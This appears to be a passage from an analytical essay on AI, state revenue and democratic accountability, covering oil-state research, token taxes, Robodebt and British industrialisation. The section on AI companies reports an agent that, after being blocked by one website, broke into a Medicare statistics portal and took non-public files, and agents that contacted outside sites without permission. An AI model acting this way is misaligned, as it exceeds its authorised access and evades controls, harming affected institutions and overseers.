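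The argument is weakest where it assumes that a lower return on spending will lead to less spending. Pensioners do little paid work and most will never do more, yet democracies spend heavily on them. The National's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026) reports that people over 65 will make up 27 per cent of Britain's population by 2075, up from 18 per cent in 2024, and that ageing could add almost 10 per cent of GDP to the pressure on public finances. A government that cared only about its return would have cut pensions long ago. Democracies have kept them largely because pensioners vote and younger voters expect to grow old. So a state can lose its financial reason to look after people and still spend on them, as long as they keep their influence over who governs.

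### What oil did to democracy

Rentier states are the closest historical test. A rent is income from owning something scarce, and a rentier state lives mainly on rents, typically from selling oil abroad, instead of taxes on its people's work. If depending on its people for money makes a state respond to them, oil states should be less democratic than similar states without oil.

The political scientist Michael Ross found that states that rely on oil exports tend to be less democratic. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), he compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, matching each state's reliance on oil exports with its score five years later on a scale of democracy from 0 to 10. He allowed for national income and for how democratic the state already was. A state as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 would score about 1.5 points lower because of it. Ross found some support for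 the explanation that governments with oil money tax their citizens less and so face less pressure to answer to them, but also for two others. Oil states spent more on their armed forces, and fewer of their people moved into the industrial and service jobs that go with democracy elsewhere.

Oil states may have differed from other states before they had oil, so comparing countries can make those earlier differences look like effects of oil. To avoid this problem, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed the same countries over time in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data going back to 1800. They tested whether a country became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals grew, and compared its path with those of neighbours without such income. They found no general move towards dictatorship, and several of their estimates suggested a move towards democracy.

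Later studies again found evidence that oil hinders democracy. Kevin Tsui, in *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011), looked at the size of oil discoveries, which depends more on geology than on politics. He estimated that a find of 100 billion barrels, roughly Iraq's original endowment, leaves a country almost 20 percentage points below its democratic trend thirty years later. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil made transitions to democracy less likely only after the 1970s. During that decade, many governments nationalised their oil and began to collect income that had previously gone to foreign companies.

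If that is right, who receives the money from oil matters more to politics than whether a country has oil. The same would probably hold for AI, so a government that took over its AI industry might harm democracy more than one that taxed it.

Existing institutions also make a difference. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but already fairly democratic states did not. Norway is the usual example. When it found oil in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Norwegians can still vote their government out, even though the country's oil fund is now worth more than 300,000 dollars per citizen.

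Oman began to export oil in the same decade under an absolute ruler. Drago and Laine cite a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than 8,000 dollars per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where a small circle around the president kept the money, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which pushed Oman's rulers, like those of most Gulf monarchies, to spend on their people.

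Omanis got clinics and schools without gaining the power to remove their ruler. Irwin and colleagues are therefore wrong to list Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty. A state that no longer needs its people's taxes can still treat them well, but in Oman this depended on a threat that AI-run policing could remove, as the previous section explained.

Norway is a more hopeful precedent for today's democracies. Its institutions were in place before the oil income arrived, as theirs would be before income from AI. But Norway is only a partial test of the argument, because most of its public revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and the state has always needed Norwegians as police officers, soldiers and officials.

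### Why a tax on AI might not resemble oil money

Kulveit and colleagues concede that taxes on AI could keep people from starving, but they expect a state that lives on such taxes to have little incentive to give its citizens a say. Goldstein and Salib think this misreads the theory of the rentier state. They cite the economist Hazem Beblawi, who in 1987 restricted the term to states that live mainly on rents from abroad, which excludes even large domestic rents, and where only a few people take part in producing the rent. The Gulf monarchies meet both conditions, and their governments own the oil outright, so they can collect its value without taxing anyone.

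Goldstein and Salib argue that privately owned domestic AI would be different. The state would need the owners to pay their taxes and keep the systems running. If the owners refused, the state would lose revenue, just as it does when workers strike. Whether the tax falls on capital or labour makes little difference.

Critics also argue that voters will not accept destitution. If AI displaces most workers, the people who want redistribution will be a large majority rather than a poor minority, and politicians will compete for their votes. Redistribution would also address the fear that the economy will stop serving people, because recipients would spend the money and remain the main customers even if AI systems made nearly everything they bought.

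Goldstein and Salib also doubt that wages will collapse. People may prefer a human to a machine in some jobs, and may pay more for one as they grow richer. Even if AI is better at every job, it may be more valuable to use it for some jobs and leave others to people. Suppose some computing power could either earn 500 dollars an hour designing drugs or replace one bookkeeper. An employer would pay the bookkeeper close to 500 dollars an hour before taking computing power away from drug design. Wages stay high, however, only while AI is scarce compared with the valuable work it could do. If computing power becomes so plentiful that its next best use earns two dollars an hour, the bookkeeper's wage falls towards two dollars, which may be too low to live on, especially if data centres have driven up the price of energy or land.

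The point about Beblawi's definition is correct, but AI income earned at home could have the same effect as rent from abroad. Foreign rent frees a government from its people because the money doesn't depend on a productive population at home. With AI, a few thousand engineers and owners might produce most of the country's output, and the state would then depend on them. Strikes have given ordinary people leverage because most of them work, but a strike by AI owners would help the public only if the public owned the AI.

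### Who owns the AI

Goldstein and Salib recognise this and complain that Kulveit and colleagues say little about ownership. They list four possible ownership arrangements and expect democratic politics to differ greatly between them.

In one scenario, the government owns a single dominant AI system. Their reply about taxes then fails, because the state has no private owners to bargain with and resembles a Gulf monarchy in the respect they consider most important. Elections could still keep the government responsive, as in Norway. But they point out that Norway's government needs both voters' consent and private companies' help to extract its oil. A government with a sufficiently capable AI might not need such help. Voters would then be the only remaining check, and a government with AI-run police and soldiers could ignore them.

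In another, a handful of companies sell similar systems and compete fiercely. This would push prices down, so much of the gain would go to customers, whom the state could also tax. But a few owners might still receive most of the income. Goldstein and Salib do not think even a single private owner would be a great danger in a democracy, because a majority can vote to expropriate the company or regulate it heavily. The majority will keep wanting to do so as long as a small minority of voters produces most of the output. Voters would gain from this, although growth would suffer. As evidence, they note that democracies have long kept tax rates high for top earners.

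This argument is good as long as the vote can be enforced. Someone must serve the court order, audit the accounts and, if the company resists, enter the data centre. If the tax office and the police run on the company's AI, the government needs the company's help to act against it. If the government has its own AI, it can seize the company, but it then owns the source of its own income. Expropriation could therefore replace private ownership by a few with a single government system, the case in which the tax argument fails. The government could avoid this by immediately giving all the shares to the public, but it would be giving up the income and control it had just won.

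A third possibility is that many cheap models can do most valuable work, so millions of people own useful AI. The reply is most convincing in this case, because the state would need a broad public to pay tax, much as it does now. Goldstein and Salib also note that redistribution would help spread ownership, since people who receive money can buy assets.

Owning a machine gives a person less leverage than being able to work, because a government can confiscate a computer and run it without its owner, while arresting nurses leaves it with nobody to care for the sick. Seizing property from millions of people against their will currently takes a great many willing officials, which protects small owners. AI that enforced the state's orders would remove much of that protection. Owners would keep some if their machines were scattered and hard to find, but little if they owned shares in a few large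 data centres.

Finally, billions of AI agents might own themselves and sell their work to buy energy and computing power. The state would then depend on taxes from the agents rather than from people. People could vote for a high tax on the agents, but the agents could refuse to pay it. Goldstein and Salib's comparison with a strike would still apply, but the agents would have the leverage.

These cases show that a democracy can live on taxes from AI without turning into an oil monarchy. But this reply depends on either wide ownership or elections whose results the government has to obey. AI-run enforcement weakens both, so the tax argument can't be judged without considering who controls the state's use of force.

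### Taxes on AI use

Most proposals start with revenue. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options including taxes on data centres, chips, personal data and employers who automate. Of these options, the token tax has attracted the most attention in 2026. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and AI companies generally charge by the token.

Irwin and colleagues would add a percentage tax to the price of tokens. The country where the user lives would collect it. Collecting it there matters because AI companies can shift their profits to low-tax countries, and because most countries have no leading AI company. Without such a tax, a country that buys its AI from abroad could lose both wages and tax revenue, with no AI profits to replace them.

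Collecting the tax would be difficult. The company knows how many tokens its model has used, but the tax office sees only the finished text, which the model could have split into tokens in several ways. Many models also produce reasoning that the customer never sees. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud companies that rent out computing power check the count. If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard amount for each type of model, as Norway does with oil companies that might understate their sales. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the company's systems. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to do the first two, so for now only audits would be available. A business that runs a freely available model on its own computers would escape all three methods unless governments tracked the chips.

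The tax base also raises objections. National Law Review's *Will Businesses be Taxed for Using AI?* points out that inefficient models use far more tokens for the same task, so the bill would depend more on the choice of model than on the value of the work. Taxing the price of tokens rather than their number reduces this problem, since an inefficient model's tokens can be sold for less. But a tax on price weakens one of Irwin and colleagues' own arguments. They prefer a token tax to a tax on computation because the number of tokens in an answer stays the same when a model becomes cheaper to run. If competition passes the saving on to customers, though, a tax set as a percentage of the price falls too.

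Politics may be the larger obstacle. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed American digital companies, and could do so again. Irwin and colleagues hope that groups of countries will act together, with the European Union as a model. Ben Ansell, an Oxford professor, proposed an international token tax in a report for a British think tank, but he warns that Britain could hardly impose one alone. British firms would pay a tax that their foreign rivals didn't, and American and Chinese companies would have to submit to constant British audits. According to The National, his fallback is a tax on unearned income from AI.

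The United States can act without anyone's permission. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that a bill introduced in the House of Representatives would take 2 per cent of the value of an AI company's tokens or 3 per cent of its AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise automatically if unemployment went above 5 per cent, and the money would pay for jobs in fields such as building and child care. If the intelligence curse is real, an automatic rise has the advantage of committing lawmakers while they still need workers' money and votes. Irwin and colleagues want early legislation for the same reason, though a later legislature could still repeal it.

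A token tax replaces lost revenue, but it does little to make the state need its people. The version Irwin and colleagues prefer comes closest. It taxes only final consumers, so a government that relies on it has some reason, though a weak one, to want them to have money. If the state gives a household 100 dollars and the household spends it all on AI services with a 10 per cent tax, the state gets back about nine dollars. Because businesses are exempt, an insurer could also replace its whole claims department with AI systems and pay no token tax on them.

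### Shared ownership and tools for workers

Wider ownership would address the problem more directly. Osmonbekov reports that US Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with the proceeds held as shares for the American public. People would then have an income from AI that didn't depend on a job.

Whether citizens would also have leverage depends on who controls the shares. A public fund puts half of each company under the influence of whoever runs the fund, and the evidence from nationalised oil suggests that this is risky. Politicians can also change what a fund pays out. In 2016 Alaska's governor roughly halved the yearly dividend that residents receive from the state's oil fund, and the courts allowed it. Voting shares in people's own names would be harder to take away. But they would give people leverage only if enough of them voted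 together, and someone who holds one share in two hundred million has little reason to study how to use it.

Technology that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them would keep people necessary, which taxes and shares would not do. For this reason, Drago and Laine favour an economy built around human labour, and take oil states that diversify as their model. Irwin and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's view that technology brings broad prosperity only if it makes workers more productive and workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gain.

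Tax systems now encourage companies to replace workers, because most countries tax work more heavily than machines. Suppose a worker costs 100 to employ plus 30 in taxes on labour, and an untaxed AI system that does the same job costs 115. The company chooses the AI, though the worker would be cheaper if neither were taxed. Equal taxes on labour and capital, one of the options Ramzanali lists, would reverse that choice, but not if the AI cost 20.

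The same limit applies to subsidies for training. A bill in the US Congress would give companies a tax credit for 30 per cent of what they spend on teaching employees to work with AI, up to 2,500 dollars per employee each year. The credit could persuade a company to train and keep an employee who would do the job better with AI than AI would alone. If the employee would add nothing, the company would save far more by cutting the salary than it could claim for the training.

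## Legitimacy and accountability when AI systems and AI companies exercise power

People might have good reason to object to how a state rules them even if it taxes AI heavily, shares out the money and leaves everyone richer than today. Many philosophers think that a government its people cannot remove, like Oman's, is not legitimate, however generous it is. The question of legitimacy also arises for AI companies, whose decisions now affect many people who never chose to deal with them.

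### Why good results are not enough

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) judges power by what it is used for, how it is used and who uses it. The aim has to be justified, and the procedure has to be fair. For a government decision, fairness means treating like cases alike, letting people understand and contest the result, and being able to dismiss officials who persistently misbehave. The people in charge also need the authority to decide. The more an institution matters in people's lives, the more its authority should come from those people.

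During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, health authorities hoped that phones could warn people who had been near someone infected. An app would probably have worked best if it shared its data with the officials who traced contacts by hand, but that could have put everyone's contacts in one central database. Apple and Google, whose software runs nearly all smartphones, chose a design that protected privacy but could not support manual tracing. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar objects that the companies should not have made this decision, because democracies have public health authorities to make it.

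Lazar argues that power over others needs defending even when the people who hold it do good. Such power exposes people to interference in their lives, puts some above others however kindly the powerful behave, and takes decisions about a shared society away from the people who live in it. These objections still stand even if good results outweigh them.

Some philosophers give results more weight. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following it than by relying on their own judgement. On this view, an AI system that allocated hospital beds more fairly than any official might have a strong claim to obedience, though Raz allowed that in some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. But someone has to check that the system does better, and keep checking.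 If only the people who run it can test it, nobody else can tell whether it does, so even someone who cares only about results has a reason to want accountability.

Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that government is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the community can find out whether those who govern them have the right to do so and are doing it properly. The powerful therefore owe explanations to the whole community as well as to the people their decisions affect, such as someone refused a visa. AI makes these explanations harder to give because companies keep their systems secret and the systems have too many parts for any one person to understand. A model that has learned from data may also rely on billions of numerical relationships that even its makers can't interpret.

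Software can also concentrate power. Courts in many parts of the United States use a program called COMPAS to help decide whom to detain before trial. According to Lazar, the head of the company that sells it can affect thousands of cases by choosing one definition of fairness over another, which is more influence than any judge has over other judges' decisions.

### One debt, from rule to appeal

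Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, shows how an official decision can lose these protections when software takes it over. The government used the scheme to reclaim welfare payments from people who had supposedly earned more than they reported. The software was simple automation, not advanced AI. It compared two records, did some arithmetic and generated letters.

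A student might earn 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then stop work and claim a benefit of 500 dollars a fortnight for the other half. Even if the student reports every payment correctly, tax records will show 26,000 dollars of income in a year when the student was also on welfare, which may look suspicious.

A human official starts from the legal rule that the benefit depends on what the student earned each fortnight. The official asks for payslips or calls the employer, sees that the job ended before the benefit began, and closes the case. If the official decides that the student owes money, they can explain which fortnights were overpaid and how they know, and the file shows who made the decision. The student can ask for a review and then go to a tribunal, which can examine the official's reasons.

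Under Robodebt, the software divided 26,000 dollars by 26 and treated the student as having earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 100 a fortnight. The software would then calculate an overpayment of 450 dollars for each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, or 5,850 dollars in total, although the student owes nothing. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission on the scheme explains on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially likely to misjudge students, because Australia's academic year and tax year do not coincide.

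The legal rule had dropped out of the planning before the first letter went out. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, recounts the events from the Commission's report. Officials had previously averaged income only rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other evidence. In November 2014 the Department of Social Services received legal advice that the proposed averaging did not comply with the law. The Commission found no evidence that the department passed this advice on at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme. A later briefing to a minister mentioned that the law might have to change, but the Cabinet proposal left this out.

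According to *Robodebt*, an account of the scheme by the Australian Greens political party, the notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt. Recipients had to disprove the debt or pay it. Because the scheme began with apparent overpayments from 2010 to 2013, some people needed payslips several years old.

Officials no longer exercised discretion because none of them had to look at a case before the letter was sent. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the Commission called the system "extremely rigid" because the coded rules stayed in force until someone changed them. The department wanted to raise as many debts in a week as its staff usually raised in a year, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. By the end of 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week.

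People could still appeal, and some won. On 8 March 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal explicitly found the averaging method unlawful. But the departments had no system for noticing what such rulings meant for other cases, so they kept using it. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into the scheme that year. The Commission found that officials in both departments set out to mislead and impede that investigation. The government then cited the Ombudsman's report in the scheme's defence, although the report had not addressed whether the scheme was legal.

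Blame was hard to place because the officials who met the recipients had not designed the scheme. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, the same month the Federal Court declared a debt raised that way unlawful. The Royal Commission did not publish its findings on who had known what until 2023. A later inquiry found that a former head of the Department of Human Services had breached the public service law 13 times, partly by misrepresenting legal advice.

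The government had raised 1.73 billion dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It settled a class action by refunding about 430,000 debts worth more than 720 million dollars and paying further compensation. The scheme was meant to save money, but the Greens cite the Commission's finding that it cost the state 565 million dollars. According to The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'*, the Commission also identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices, and it was confident there had been others.

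Staff time had limited how many people the department could pursue, and Robodebt's automation removed this limit before anyone had checked whether the policy was lawful. This doesn't show that advanced AI would make bad decisions, and a modern language model might have read the student's payslips and dropped the case. But a more capable system would remove the limit in more areas of government. It would also be harder to challenge than Robodebt, whose flaw was simple enough for a lawyer to find with a calculator.

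Robodebt's targeting of welfare recipients fits the argument about leverage, because they paid little tax and few could afford a lawyer. The Commission wrote that the scheme exemplified a view of them as "a drag on the national economy". If AI left many more people living on state payments, they too would depend on the kind of officials who ran Robodebt. Their numbers would also make them harder to ignore as voters, provided that elections still decided who governed.

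### When companies make the decisions

AI companies decide which requests their models refuse, what risks are acceptable and when a model is ready for release. Lazar points out that a model automatically enforces its maker's rules on millions of users, and that the rules are often vague and leave users no way to appeal. Companies call this making their models safe. Lazar grants that this is partly true, but thinks the companies are also governing their users.

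Every business chooses what to sell, and a customer whose request an AI company refuses can go elsewhere, but people who bear a risk without being customers don't have that option. On 19 June 2026, for example, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After one Australian health agency's website blocked it, the agent broke into a separate statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved data that included non-public files. The portal held no individual patient histories, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached any patient records.

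Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, at least 29 days later and 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia, the renamed department that had run Robodebt, noticed the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it arrived.

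Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to establish more facts before telling anyone about the breach, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He called its response "not good enough" and said it would now give notice even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both acknowledged that notification had been voluntary and said they would welcome a legal duty to notify. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* quotes Kwon as saying that "the representatives of society need to make more decisions".

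The companies disclose a good deal voluntarily, but they decide what the public learns. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, and in July it announced a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face the day after it happened. But when its agents wrote to several outside websites without permission, it treated this as a research finding, and it has since conceded that neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting such cases, as SiliconANGLE reports. Independent researchers have found further incidents that they say OpenAI knew about and did not disclose, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

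Public bodies with a legal duty to report can be slow too. Auditors found that Services Australia had reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. That delay was worse than OpenAI's from August to September, but in the agency's case an auditor could count the late reports in its records and publish the result.

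On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of about 1.5 trillion US dollars, the non-profit Center for AI Safety made a broader accusation in a statement that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The statement, as quoted in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could concentrate power and escape human control. The signers included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and both supporters and opponents of faster AI development, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The organisers also object that in February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development on its own if its safety measures fell short, and allege that it lobbied to weaken AI bills in California and New York.

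Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. It had told the Associated Press in September that it had been calling for regulation for several years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports. That month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and report incidents. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same.

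The statement objects to Anthropic having its power at all, as well as to how it uses it, so being more careful than its competitors can't fully answer the objection. Anthropic promised to pause and then withdrew the promise, and nobody outside the company could hold it to its word. The same is true of its cautious decisions, such as its choice to delay training its next model at the end of November. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, finds a similar gap in essays by Altman and Amodei about AI's future. Each presents his company as a natural guide to a future for all humanity, though neither company answers to the public for that role.

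Letting governments decide how AI models are used would not always protect people better. The White House has demanded that Anthropic remove some of its restrictions on how the US Department of Defense uses its models, and the two sides are still in court. An elected government has a better claim to make military decisions than a company has. But if the restrictions prevent abuses, the company is checking the government's power, as soldiers and officials do when they refuse an order. Limits set by legislatures and courts would be safer, because a company can drop its own when a contract is at stake.

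On 12 November non-profits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs cite California's law against unfair business practices and company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to the trade publication Claims Journal. Unlike a petition, a court can compel companies to produce documents and order them to stop. But it has to decide whether a business practice is unlawful or unfair, which is a poor substitute for a public decision about how much risk to accept.

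### How AI could improve accountability

Human officials do not set a high standard for AI systems to meet. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared how American immigration judges decided asylum cases. Colombians who applied in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of success before one judge and 88 per cent before another in the same building. No fair procedure should produce such a gap, and an automated system that applied the same criteria to everyone could close it.

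Robodebt was also consistent, because it applied the same bad formula to everyone. This made it more harmful, but in one respect easier to correct. Once the government accepted that averaging alone could not prove a debt, it could identify the debts based on averaging and refund hundreds of thousands of them. If thousands of officials had each made different mistakes, people would have had to prove the errors in their own cases one at a time. An automated system's errors are therefore easier to correct in bulk, if someone can force its operator to admit them.

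Complete records are a further advantage. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of training and test runs. By October it was using its own models to search about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents, at a cost of more than 500,000 US dollars a day. No employer could search the actions of its human staff in such detail. But OpenAI held the records, and the Australian government, whose portal was breached, had noticed nothing. Records improve accountability only as far as outsiders can see them or rely on the company to report what it finds.

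AI may also provide legal help to people who can't afford a lawyer. In 2016 the creator of DoNotPay, a simple chatbot, said it had helped drivers in London and New York overturn 160,000 parking tickets. The US Federal Trade Commission later accused the company of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it was as good as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000. Current models are much more capable, and could have listed the evidence Robodebt recipients needed and drafted their appeals.

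That would have saved many people money and distress, but it might not have ended the scheme sooner. The departments ignored tribunal rulings against them, and the tribunal did not generally publish first-level decisions in welfare cases, so one person's win did little to help the next. Cheap legal help would do more if tribunals published such decisions and agencies had to apply them to everyone in the same position. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing significant first-level decisions and creating a system to bring them to senior officials' attention.

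### What each remedy would restore

**Duties to explain** give people the means to contest a decision. The Commission recommended that departments tell people when they automate decisions, explain the process in plain language and open the rules to independent experts. This would probably have exposed the error in Robodebt, because the formula itself was the problem. A model that learns from data has no such formula to publish. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Lazar holds that those who govern with such a model must also show that its training data were suitable, that its decisions are robust and that it reaches them for the right reasons. The last of these is often impossible to show with today's models. On Lazar's argument, a government that can't show it should not govern with the model, even if the results look good.

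An explanation does not oblige anyone to act on it. The tribunal explained in March 2017 why Robodebt's averaging was unlawful, but the scheme ran for more than two further years. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, add that the legal rules on giving reasons and reviewing decisions still assume a human official. They propose treating the most powerful AI systems as actors in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. They don't mean that AI is a person, but their proposal could make it easier for people to blame a system for their own decisions. Ministers and officials chose every feature of Robodebt, and blaming the system would have suited them.

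Outside testing gives the public information that does not come from the companies being judged. Its value depends on who chooses the testers, what they can see and what happens if a model fails. Evaluators who work inside a company at its invitation may learn a lot, but the company can withdraw the invitation. The Ombudsman's experience with Robodebt shows the risk of relying on the cooperation of the people under investigation. In December 2025 Australia gave its new AI Safety Institute only an advisory role, as IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports. The government changed its approach after the Medicare breach and now plans to have the institute assess models independently and to create a regulator that can penalise companies for refusing, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

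**Incident reporting** lets affected people protect themselves and regulators see patterns. Australian firms must already disclose some intrusions within 72 hours. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) describes this rule as a possible model for AI companies. If the same deadline had applied from when OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach, Australia would have known by 15 August, almost four weeks sooner than it did. But a company that never looks for incidents has nothing to report, and one that conceals them may go unpunished if nobody else can detect them. A reporting duty therefore works best with a duty to keep records and let inspectors search them.

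**Liability** restores the penalty that is part of accountability. Australian police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and were not investigating OpenAI. Hacking laws generally require proof that a person meant to break in, and OpenAI says it never intended the breach. A government review has therefore suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove criminal intent when many engineers and software systems were involved, but a court would have to decide what steps were reasonable for a new technology.

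The size of a penalty matters less than who pays it. When the Australian government compensated Robodebt's victims, taxpayers covered the cost, not the officials responsible. A company worth more than a trillion dollars might also be able to afford a fine that would ruin most businesses. If a model did harm on the scale that AI companies themselves warn of, a penalty afterwards would come too late.

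To bring back the official who could look at the student's payslips and close the case, an agency also has to employ enough people with the time and authority to overrule the software. The Commission recommended more face-to-face support and more social workers for vulnerable recipients, which would mean spending some of the money that automation saves.

The remedies also do not settle who should decide what risks a company may impose on everyone else. Australia's parliamentary inquiry went some way towards a public decision. It proposed that companies be required to give security agencies early access to new models they want to train in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Australia can ask for this partly because OpenAI and Anthropic both want to use large data centres that still need its government's clearance.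 A country without land, electricity or customers that the companies need would have much less bargaining power.

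## How long Britain's institutions took to adjust to industrialisation

Reporting duties, inspectors and penalties for AI companies all need legislation, and legislatures have been slow to pass such laws before. Britain began to industrialise in the second half of the eighteenth century, before any other country. It then took more than a hundred years to establish the labour laws, public services and voting rights that people now expect of an industrial democracy. Its history is a well-documented case of how quickly institutions adjust to new machines and what makes them adjust.

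### The handloom weavers

Making cotton cloth takes two main steps, spinning raw cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn into cloth. In the early eighteenth century it took more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton by hand. By about 1795 factory machines had cut this to 300 hours. Many people who had spun at home lost that work, but the cheap yarn raised demand for weaving, which families could still do at home on a handloom. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, describe the years from about 1780 to 1800 as weaving's golden age, when by some accounts a weaver earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

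Then manufacturers adopted the power loom, a weaving machine that needed a factory. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. By the mid-1820s a boy minding two of them could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home. Handloom weavers' average earnings fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, and the purchasing power of those earnings more than halved. According to a parliamentary committee's later figures, a weaver's weekly income between 1818 and 1825 bought less than two-fifths as much flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat as it had around 1800.

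Factory jobs did not make up for this. In 1820 factories employed about 11,000 weavers, while 240,000 people still worked at handlooms. Factory pay stayed at around 120 pence a week, and average pay across the cotton industry fell from 200 pence a week in 1806 to 108 in 1820. Yet methods were changing faster in cotton than in any other British industry, and in the middle of that period cotton made up about two-fifths of the country's exports.

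The power loom was probably not the only cause of the fall in weavers' pay. Pay per piece was already falling soon after 1800, when hardly any power looms existed. Weaving was cheap to start and easy to learn, and the number of handloom weavers more than doubled between 1788 and 1820, so they were also competing with one another. Workers can therefore lose much of their bargaining power while machines still do only a small part of their work.

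Weavers had few means of resisting. Most could not vote, and Manchester, the centre of the cotton trade, had no member of Parliament. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime for workers to band together for higher pay. Factory owners agreed not to hire anyone who had left another local employer, and the government did nothing to stop them. Parliament rejected a minimum wage for weavers in 1808.

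Many weavers concluded that they needed a different Parliament. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered at St Peter's Field in Manchester to demand political reform. Cavalry charged the crowd, killing up to 18 people and injuring hundreds in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre, according to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*. Within months Parliament passed new restrictions on public meetings and the radical press.

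The economist David Ricardo entered Parliament the same year. He had long believed that machinery helped workers, and there was some evidence for this, since spinners had found work as weavers. In 1817 another economist, John Barton, wrote to him that machines could reduce the demand for labour. Ricardo rejected the argument, and in 1819 he still told the House of Commons that machines did not reduce demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* accepting that machines could leave workers worse off. He wrote in a letter that if machinery could do all the work people did, there would be no demand for labour.

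Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed Ricardo's mind, because he had already considered and dismissed Barton's theory. They acknowledge that nobody has established when he changed it. Some historians read the new chapter more hopefully, as a claim that machines would in the long run lead to more saving and so to more jobs.

### Growth without higher wages

Other workers did better than the weavers, but for decades they gained little from economic growth. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) names this period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described how English workers stayed poor while their employers grew rich. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker grew by 46 per cent and the average real wage by 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker grew by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent.

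The worst years for workers were from 1800 to 1830, when the famous inventions spread but the average real wage did not grow. Someone who started work at 15 in 1800 would have reached 45 without seeing that average rise. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, while the share going to profits more than doubled. Labour's share did not recover until around 1900.

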